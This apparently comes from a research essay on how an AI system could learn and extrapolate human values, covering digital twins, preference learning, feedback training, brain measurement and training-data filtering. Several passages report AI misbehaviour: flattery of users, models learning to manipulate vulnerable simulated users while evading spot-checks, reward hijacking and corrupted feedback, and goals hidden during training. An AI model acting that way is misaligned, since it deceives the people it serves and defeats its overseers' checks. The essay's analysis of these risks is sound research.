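| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were barely more useful than giving everybody the most common answer. The interview closed half of the gap between that baseline and people's agreement with themselves, and the interview and survey together closed two-thirds. A smaller open model reached 75.2% after the researchers trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. The content of the interviews mattered much more than their style, since bullet-point summaries did almost as well as full transcripts (68.7%).

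The model was much worse at predicting people's choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The model overestimated how often people would choose the option that earned them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but may not capture how this affects their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The difference between what people say about themselves and what they do could be informative for extrapolation. A man who calls himself generous but keeps the money may have an ideal he fails to live up to, though he may also just be flattering himself.

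Simulations can also misrepresent a population as a whole. Even with the interview and survey, the simulated answers varied only 87% as much as the real ones, and the average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants. A system that consulted such simulations in place of people would overestimate how much people agree on individual questions and how closely their opinions on different questions are linked. This is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to act only where people's wishes cohere.

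The simulations also exaggerated change. In the five experiments, they correctly predicted which treatments had large or small effects, but typically overestimated the effects by a factor of about five. If they exaggerated as much when extrapolating, a simulated Fred would change his mind far too easily.

### Disappointing digital twins

Businesses have begun to sell language models that imitate particular people, usually called digital twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) thought the evidence for them was thin. The first version of the Stanford study had reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, and another study, Twin-2K-500, 88% for twins of about 2,000 people. Both figures are the twin's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers, which can make them sound more impressive than they are. In the revised Stanford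 data, giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure.

The people in Twin-2K-500 had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Peng and colleagues invited them back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

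By this measure, random answers scored 0.629 and the language model with no information about the person scored 0.734. With 14 demographic facts it scored 0.746, and with everything the person had answered it scored 0.748. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. The full set of answers helped the twins predict who would score higher than whom, but the average correlation with the real answers was only about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

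The Stanford results look much better, probably for several reasons. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. The 2026 revision also used a newer model. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. The study by Peng and colleagues is probably the better guide to extrapolation, because a question about what Fred would want after years of reflection is much further from anything he has said than a question about luxury goods.

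*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality. Models given a person's own writing mostly predicted scores close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but its improvement was limited. The average error was often low, but a model can achieve that without any information about the individual. If most people score around 3 out of 5 for extraversion, guessing 3 for everyone will produce a small error.

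Predicting groups is easier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts how different groups of Europeans will answer surveys. It had no interviews or records of individuals. On new questions from familiar families of surveys, it misplaced about 4.5% of the answers, compared with 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing what the country as a whole thought.

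The people in these tests are also a narrow sample of those CEV covers. Park and colleagues interviewed Americans in English, and don't know whether their method would work as well elsewhere. Within their sample, the richer information reduced differences in accuracy by education, income and political ideology, but increased the difference between people who attended religious services often and those who didn't from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

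All these tests compare a simulation with what people say or do now, so they can't show whether it would extrapolate anyone correctly. Suppose a long period of reflection would change 30 of Fred's 150 survey answers. A system that correctly predicted all his reflective answers would score 80% against the answers he gives today. Another system could get the same score by making 30 random mistakes. To tell the two apart, researchers would need data from people who had reflected for a long time, and the deliberation experiments provide only a few days of reflection.

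### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

Nobody wrote a theory of human values into these models. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this was evidence against an old worry held by Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers. They worried that any wish short enough to write down would leave out something that matters. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a genie. You wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it, although you also wanted her to be alive and unhurt.

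As Barnett reads them, MIRI's researchers thought it would be hard to write a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and also hard to make an AI pursue the outcomes the function rates highly. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to solving the first problem, because programmers can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a reasonable answer. He stresses that he isn't accusing anyone of having predicted that AI would fail to understand people, or claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

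Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that there is a lot to get in because human values are complicated. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of the mechanism, but the lack of them isn't what stops anyone from building one. He granted that he hadn't expected anything like GPT-4, so he hadn't worded his older explanations to prevent the misunderstanding.

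Barnett thought Yudkowsky had answered a claim Barnett hadn't made. He accepted another reader's summary that programmers can now refer to roughly human values with a very short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. One objection was that code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone would be slow and wouldn't know the circumstances, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and have access to everything the AI knew.

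Barnett seems right that programmers can now consult a fairly good model of ordinary moral judgement before anyone has built a superintelligence, and it isn't obvious from the older writings that anyone expected this. But ordinary judgement is a lower standard than CEV, which Barnett himself regards as an aspiration and not as a minimum for survival. A model trained on everything written before 1800 could have predicted very well what most people of the time thought about marriage or slavery. It might also have described abolitionists' arguments, since its archive would have included them. Its accuracy in predicting majority opinion wouldn't have shown whether it could infer that more reflection would favour those arguments.

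Another commenter argued that a more powerful system needs a more exact specification. Suppose a language model wrongly approves one terrible plan in every million it evaluates. A person who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly miss the mistake, but a system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand such terrible plans, and may well choose one if it scores highly.

The rest of the argument was about motivation. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that an AI with false beliefs will keep making wrong predictions, while an AI with the wrong preferences can predict as well as any other. An opponent answered that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise false statements. The critic replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expected good behaviour to serve that goal.

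A more technical comment concerned how many bits it takes to specify a goal to an AI that already has a good model of the world. As the model improves, human values take fewer bits to specify, but so do other goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits and a rival goal that fits the training equally well takes 30. A simplicity prior then favours the rival by about 1,000 to 1. If a larger archive of human writing cut both figures by 20 bits, the system would know Fred much better, but the odds would stay the same because the rival would still be 10 bits shorter.

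## What questions, feedback and brain measurement add

Unlike a system that can only read an archive, one in contact with people could ask Fred whether he wanted the diamond or the box, let him correct its guesses, or measure his brain. Some people who have thought about CEV don't agree that the system should ask him anything.

### Reading values without asking

In his essay *Mirrors and Paintings* (2008), Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to get its idea of what is right from the state of human brains rather than by asking people. It might scan the brains without damaging them, or infer their state very precisely from behaviour. He does not want the information to pass through "the noisy, blurry, destructive filter of human beings trying to guess their own morals".

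There is some evidence that people's explanations of their moral views are unreliable. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then used a trick clipboard to reverse two of the statements on the completed form. Asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. A system that asked these people for their reasons would have recorded reasons for things they hadn't believed.

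The case for asking questions comes from an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss CEV. One participant had suggested training an AI to understand its designers' ideals, much as programmers train software to read handwriting, and having it ask for clarification when it was unsure. Another, Vladimir Nesov, referred him to Yudkowsky's essay. The first participant, who had worked in software testing, asked how anyone would find out whether the AI's scan of a person worked. In his example, the AI scans him and reports that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. The AI might know him better than he knows himself, or it might have a bug. He thought nobody would trust such a scan until decades of experience had shown that it did better than introspection.

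A small calculation supports him. Suppose Fred and a system both answer the same yes-or-no questions about what Fred wants. Fred is right 95% of the time, the system is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on a share of the questions equal to

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059

and when they disagree, the system is right 84% of the time. But if Fred were the one with 99% accuracy and the system had 95%, they would still disagree on 5.9% of the questions, and the system would then be right only 16% of the time. Counting disagreements therefore can't show which of them to believe.

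Nesov answered that the designers should make the AI correct on strong theoretical grounds. Tests would only check the theory's assumptions where the designers expected a check to be possible. The AI would have to give predictably better answers even where the person disagreed, and nobody could put some of the questions to a human. The tester took him to mean a program simple enough for people to prove that it was a good scientist. It would design the scanner and calibrate its own models of the brain, and people would only need to spot-check its work. The tester thought this was a pretty good argument. Nesov said it was closer to what he meant, but that "scientist" was probably a bad word and he had no idea what kind of system could play the role.

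A calculator that multiplies short numbers correctly is probably right about long ones we can't check directly, because we know how multiplication works. We have no comparable theory for inferring a wish from a brain state. A proof that a system reasons well from evidence wouldn't cover the normative assumptions it needs, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that evidence about behaviour doesn't determine them. So the tester seems right that somebody has to be asked something, even if that only means asking the programmers which of Fred's statements to believe.

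Questions also help when someone tries to convey values by pointing at examples. In *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, a later discussion of the essay, one reader proposed pointing an AI at violent people and telling it to tend not to do what they do. A second reader replied that this would count against breathing, since everyone who has committed genocide was breathing at the time. The second reader added that evil people don't use fusion bombs in war, so an AI trying to be as different from them as possible should use fusion bombs liberally. The first reader would switch the AI off and add fusion bombs to a list of prohibitions. The second would rather have the AI work out what distinguishes these people from people in general, and tell its makers its conclusion before acting on it.

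### Choosing what to ask

A system that can ask questions can choose the one that best separates its hypotheses, rather than relying on whatever evidence it happens to observe. Suppose it has 1,024 equally likely theories of what Fred values. If half of them predict that he will say yes to some question, a truthful answer eliminates 512. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten questions that each halve the remaining theories leave only one. Nine could not guarantee this, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible patterns.

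A poorly chosen question provides much less information. If only 1% of the theories predict a yes, the answer provides 0.08 bits on average, and the system would need more than 120 such questions to get ten bits. "Would you like someone to turn you into paperclips?" would probably provide even less, because even fewer theories would predict a yes.

Mistakes make the process slower. If Fred gives the wrong answer 10% of the time at random, even a well-chosen question provides only

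1 − (0.1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9)) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

So the system needs about 10 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 19 answers on average, and a few more to be nearly certain. This assumes that Fred's mistakes are independent of each other. If he has misunderstood the question, or is deceiving himself about Steve, he will give the same wrong answer however often the system asks.

Answers can't distinguish between theories that predict the same answers, however many the system collects. The theory that Fred is anti-rational predicts the same replies as the more sensible theory, even when the system asks him whether he is sure.

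Some systems choose their own questions. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues taught a simulated car how people wanted it to drive by showing them pairs of short drives and asking which was better. The system chose pairs for which it expected either answer to remove a lot of weight from its hypotheses about what they wanted. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the best pair by this measure may be two identical drives. The person can only pick one at random, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis without changing their relative odds. Choosing questions by expected information avoids this problem and also favours questions that people find easy to answer.

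The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. A system that only has to hand over a box needs to know whether Fred wants the diamond, and can leave the other nine bits unresolved. Questions about reflection are harder because Fred can only forecast the answer. If asked "what would you want after a thousand years of thought?", he can reply, but neither he nor anyone else has thought for that long.

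### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

If Fred knows that a system is watching him to help him, he can choose actions that teach it more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, formalizes this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn and ask questions.

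In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51. If the person ignores the robot, the best choice is to make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. The robot then infers that θ is above 0.5, which makes it 0.75 on average, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that the two were about equally valuable and made 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person would have given up 0.02 and gained 4.1. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

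A helpful teacher sometimes does things that they wouldn't do alone, so a robot that assumes they are just doing the job can misread them. A robot can also make the opposite mistake and assume that someone is teaching when they are just doing the job. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan considered a robot that doesn't know which the person is doing, and proved that it is safer for the robot to assume they are just doing the job.

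The larger problem for extrapolation is that the person in this game already knows the reward function. Fred may know how he feels about paperclips, but he doesn't know his own extrapolated volition, so he can't teach it. In 2019, Lawrence Chan and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a version where the person finds out what they like by trying things, while the robot sees only what they try. They found that people who would do better on their own weren't always easier to help. Someone who repeats whatever they enjoyed and drops whatever they didn't may be a crude learner, but the robot can infer a lot about each experience from their choices. This extends the method to tastes that Fred could discover by sampling, but not to opinions he would reach only after decades of argument.

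### What feedback training collects

Developers of language models mostly collect simpler data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, using the softmax rule for two options, then trained the first model to get high scores from the second.

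A ranking of nine answers can provide up to log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, which is a lot for a few minutes' work. But it records only which answers a contractor liked best after reading the company's guidelines, not why the contractor liked them or what the contractor would have thought a year later. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and the data don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from different values.

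Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If 60 raters slightly prefer an answer with a joke in it, and the joke humiliates the other 40, the data show only a vote of 60 to 40. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when the data don't identify who made each comparison, the usual method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival a voter places below it. A company that trains a model this way has therefore chosen a rule for combining people's wishes, perhaps without noticing. CEV uses a different rule, under which a strong wish of the 40 might outweigh a weak wish of the 60.

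A model can also easily win approval for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Other methods need fewer ratings. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model judges answers by a list of written principles, so much of the information about human values comes from whoever wrote the list. Training on mathematics or code with automatic checks collects no information about people's wishes.

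### When asking changes the answer

The wording of even a neutral question can affect the answer. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72% chose the programme over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die. A system could measure this effect by giving each wording to a random half of the population, but that wouldn't show which wording gets closer to what people want.

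A system that gains from particular answers has an incentive to find wording or conversations that produce them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models this as a decision problem in which the system can change the person's reward function. Suppose Fred would rate a day of chess at 5 and a day of gambling at 2, but a month of encouragement would make him rate gambling at 9. A system that assumes his preferences are fixed and tries to maximize his ratings over the years will turn him into a gambler. Fred will be delighted with the result by his new standards, though he would have considered it a disaster beforehand.

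Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change. Each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. For example, holding Fred to his present ratings forever would protect him from the gambling, but it would also defeat the purpose of extrapolation by stopping him from learning anything that might change his mind. Rewarding the system only for predicting Fred's answers isn't safe either, because it could do well by making him more predictable.

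In simulations that Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues published in 2024, language models learned from the approval of simulated users, and some learned to manipulate those users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

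*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single conversation can persuade people. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

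The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
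| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

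The AI seems to have won by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

CEV asks what people would want if they knew more, but if Fred changes his mind after such a conversation, a system can't assume that he did so because he now knows more. The AI had instructions to persuade by providing information, but participants could hardly tell which of its claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The number of factual claims in a conversation, whether true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

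The effects had mostly worn off by September 2026, when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect on donations was no longer detectable either. So one conversation probably wouldn't make Fred a much less reliable source of evidence, provided that the system waited a few months before relying on what he says. It is less clear that waiting would help if the system talked to him every day, because the researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them. The AI was also trying to persuade people, so the figures suggest how far an interviewer could shift people's views if its training rewarded particular answers, but don't measure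 how far a neutral one would shift them by accident.

A system might go further and place Fred in simulated surroundings, perhaps with false memories of how he got there, and watch what he does. This would provide evidence that no question could. But false memories may change what Fred wants. If he falsely remembers growing up in a monastery, for example, the system may learn what he wants with that memory rather than what he wants without it.

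### When the channel is corrupted

Ratings can also be corrupted before they reach the system. Suppose Fred rates its work by typing a number from 0 to 10. A thief may steal his password, a faulty keyboard may turn each 1 into a 10, or the system may find a way to enter tens itself. The system would then learn nothing about Fred from the ratings, even if its record of them were complete.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that an agent whose only goal is to maximise its reward may hijack its own reward function (wireheading). The paper's alternative is a goal about the state of the world. If the system's goal is for Fred to get what he wants, a rating is only evidence about that goal, and entering a false one would not help Fred get what he wants. This removes one motive for corrupting the feedback channel, but the thief and the keyboard could still mislead the system.

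More data from a corrupted channel may not help. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues show that an agent may be unable to tell a high reward from a false report of one. They suggest comparing several sources. If at most two reports about the same outcome are corrupted, five reports are enough, because a majority of at least three will be true. In general, withstanding q corrupted reports requires 2q + 1 reports in total. This works for outcomes that several people can see, but Fred may be the only witness to what he privately wants.

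A system that receives Fred's messages through a keyboard can treat every keystroke as deliberate, whereas a robot that watches him soak lentils has to pick out his deliberate actions from unlabelled patterns in its camera feed before it can infer what they are for. But the keyboard also gives an attacker one obvious target. If the system read Fred's brain directly, the attacker would have to deceive, drug or threaten Fred instead. To detect that, the system would need a definition of an uncorrupted Fred that distinguishes corruption from ordinary persuasion.

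### What brain measurement could add

Brain measurement might distinguish states that look the same in behaviour. Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved, but they still licked their lips, as rats normally do at a pleasant taste, when researchers put sugar on their tongues. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in the brain. If Fred checks his phone 200 times a day, a record of the checks couldn't show whether he enjoys them, but a good enough brain measurement might show that he wants to check it and gets hardly any pleasure from doing so.

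Cruder measurements already provide some information about preferences. In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues scanned people while they only looked at pictures of goods, then used the scans to predict better than chance which goods those people would later choose.

Researchers have made more progress with language. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned several people's brains for about 16 hours each while they listened to stories, then trained a separate decoder on each person's scans. The decoders could then recover the gist of new stories. A decoder failed on people whose scans it hadn't been trained on, and people could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues used implanted electrodes to decode sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000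 words.

These results are remarkable, but they concern what a person says to himself. If Fred tells himself that he wants to protect others from Steve, a perfect decoder of inner speech would reproduce that excuse. Fred's motives would still be filtered through his own account of them, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

Mapping the brain's wiring could reveal more. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In the same year a team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. Their data took up 1.4 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same rate one person's map would need

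1.4 × 10¹⁵ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes

or about 1.7 billion terabytes. The tissue came from surgery on someone with epilepsy, and the researchers had to cut it into thousands of thin slices. A project called MICrONS went further with mice in 2025. It recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre. Extrapolating Fred would need both kinds of data, for a region more than a million times as large, and without slicing him.

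Even a complete map requires interpretation. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't predict everything the worm does, even though it has only 302 neurons. A map shows which neurons connect but leaves out much about how strongly and quickly they affect one another. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues found a way to fill such gaps. They built a model of part of the fly's visual system from its wiring, then adjusted the unknown quantities until the model was good at detecting motion. The activity it predicted agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies.

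This worked because biologists already had good reason to think that the circuit detects motion. To model Fred's values in the same way, researchers would adjust their model until it was good at getting him what he wants, but they are still trying to find out what he wants.

*How to get that Friendly Singularity* argues that human neuroscientists should try to identify the human utility function rather than plan to leave the job to an AI scientist. This would partly meet the software tester's objection, because other people could check the theory step by step. But it would probably take much longer, and the neuroscientists would need normative assumptions as much as any AI would.

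Suppose a brain scan established that Fred wants to check his phone, gets no pleasure from it and believes he shouldn't. Behaviour alone would have left all three facts uncertain, but the scan still wouldn't determine which of them his volition should follow. Researchers could show him the result and ask. He would answer with better information about himself, though his answer might depend on whether they asked before or after he reached for the phone.

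## What systems under partial confinement could learn

A system that can scan Fred's brain, show him the result and ask what he makes of it is hardly confined. A system in a strict sandbox gets only traces of its builders. Between these extremes, builders could seal a system in with a fixed archive, give it a live feed that carries information in but not out, let it ask questions, or raise it among simulated agents.

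The table compares how fully each arrangement could supply the six inputs to extrapolation. It treats each arrangement separately, although builders could combine them, and assumes that the system understands the language it receives.

| Input | Fixed archive | One-way live feed | Questions | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual minds | People who left records, up to the closing date | People the feed covers, as they are now | Anyone who answers, including on points nobody has recorded | Only what the builders copied from real people |
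| The world | Whatever people had written down by the closing date | New facts as people report them | Whatever the people it can reach know | The rules of the simulated world |
| Wishes about oneself | Ideals in diaries, letters and sermons | Ideals people express or act on now | How someone ranks their own ideals | Ideals the builders wrote |
| Influence between people | Old arguments and their recorded effects | Changes of mind as they happen | Experiments on who hears what, and in what order | Unlimited experiments, but on agents |
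| Who counts | Who was alive at the closing date | Births and deaths, where the feed reports them | Anyone people mention | Nobody real |
| Combination | Votes, payments and strong language | The same, kept up to date | Trade-offs between one person's wishes | Exact strengths, because the builders set them |

No column includes the programmers' choices, such as which of Fred's wishes count as mistakes. A system allowed to ask questions can ask people about those choices, but it still needs a rule for interpreting the answers. It also can't learn from Fred's answers alone how strong his wishes are compared with Steve's. The strengths of two agents' wishes are known on a common scale only in the simulation.

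### After the archive closes

Researchers have built systems with closed archives of old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests one such model, TypewriterLM, on 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events before the archive's closing date show that the model has learned some history. Correct answers about later events mean that modern text has probably got into the archive. However, a model that recalls almost nothing will seem to have a clean archive, and a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern account of it.

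*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose archive ends in 1840. Its makers measured various models' error in predicting a chronicle compiled later, relative to a modern model's error, and looked for a rise after 1840. But models of older Chinese text without that cutoff also showed a rise, including one of 9% for a model whose training collection contained the chronicle itself. So even people who have built an archive can have trouble establishing what a model learned from it.

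Later changes of mind are the most obvious gap. A system with the 1913 archive could read arguments for and against war, but it could not learn how four years in the trenches changed the opinions of the people who made those arguments. Extrapolation consists of predicting such changes, and the system could try, but it would never find out whether its predictions were right.

The archive also represents the living population less well as time passes. CEV starts from everyone now alive, and about 130 million people are born each year. Ten years after the archive closed, roughly one living person in seven would have been born too late to appear in it. Others would be missing from the start because they don't write and nobody wrote about them. The system might guess that both groups resemble the people it has read about, but the archive would contain no evidence for that.

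A sealed system could test some of its predictions against parts of the archive it had set aside. It might predict the last five years of Fred's letters from the earlier ones, then compare. This would be a fair test of how well it predicts five years of change in one man, but it wouldn't reveal a bias in the archive, because the letters set aside would have the same bias. If the keepers had removed every letter in which Fred regretted his feud with Steve, the test would seem to confirm that he never regretted it.

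### Watching and asking

A live feed would let the system check its predictions against new events and correct them. For example, if somebody opened both of Fred's boxes in front of him, the feed would show which one he reached for.

A system that can only observe Fred would have to wait for informative situations to arise. Suppose a situation that would halve its remaining theories about him has a 1% chance of arising in any week. The average wait is 100 weeks, so ten such situations would take about 19 years. A system that can ask questions might get the same information in an afternoon.

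A system that only watches can't choose at random who hears an argument, so it will have trouble separating the argument's effect from the character of the people who seek it out. A system that can ask people questions could present the argument to a random group and compare their answers with everyone else's. But it would then be influencing people in order to study them, and the more it influences them, the less their answers reveal about what they would have thought without it.

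### Models that read first

Developers normally train a language model on an enormous amount of human text before sandboxing it, if they sandbox it at all. Cutting it off from the internet limits what it can look up and do, but the model keeps the general knowledge of people it got from training.

In Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins, the model achieved about 88% of its improvement over random answers without any information about the person. Sealing today's models off from Fred would therefore lower their scores on this sort of test only a little, though the remaining 12% includes most of what is distinctive about Fred.

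Developers would have to leave information out of a model's training to limit what it knows about people. Whether this works depends partly on whether the model can reconstruct what they left out.

### Finding Paris from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave code names to five large cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, or trained it further, on about 5,000 statements about each one. For instance, one statement said that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. None of the statements named the hidden city. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one and added noise to the distances.

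In principle, exact distances to three cities are usually enough to locate a city, since two distances leave two possible points on the globe and a third rules one out. When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When they asked about typical food and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, the models gave the right dish a probability of 57%. The models did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

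In another task, the models saw only the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so a model had to combine evidence from many examples. From the probabilities the models gave afterwards, the researchers could identify the coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

The ability was unreliable. The models couldn't define some of the more complicated mathematical functions they had learned to compute, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous from ordinary text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that tested both, and current models are much stronger than either.

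Researchers have also found that models infer general traits from narrow examples. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models that had learned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions that a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave in general as if it were living in that century.

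All these models had already learned a great deal about the answer. GPT-3.5 had been trained on text about Paris, so it only had to connect the code name with that city. A model with no information about France might have worked out the position of City 50337, but not what people eat there. Similarly, a system with general knowledge of people could probably infer a lot about Fred from his shopping, while a system without it would find it much harder to infer grief or loyalty from a list of purchases.

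### Leaving out a whole subject

Removing a whole subject may therefore work better than removing a single fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological weapons, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

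The filtered models did no better than chance when rating possible answers to questions on the subject one at a time, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of training data while trying to keep biology, and compared dropping whole documents with dropping individual tokens. Their largest models needed around 30 times as much compute to learn about medicine when documents were dropped, and more than 7,000 times as much when tokens were dropped. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Single tokens matter because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some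 basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

A system can also learn about a subject from neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports an experiment that removed biology articles from Wikipedia and, in a stricter version, also removed chemistry, medicine and earth science. The model from the stricter version withstood 350 steps of retraining, compared with 325 for the other, so removing three more subjects added little resistance. *DETER* (2026) describes filtering as only an estimate of what a model will learn from the remaining text. It found that models were harder to retrain when developers also trained them against some of the removed documents.

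Information about people would be far harder to remove from a text archive than information about biological weapons. A physics textbook reflects what its author expects readers to find difficult, and even a bus timetable shows when people go to work. If a filter left information about people in one-thousandth of a 550-billion-token archive, that would be 550 million tokens, about the length of 5,000 novels.

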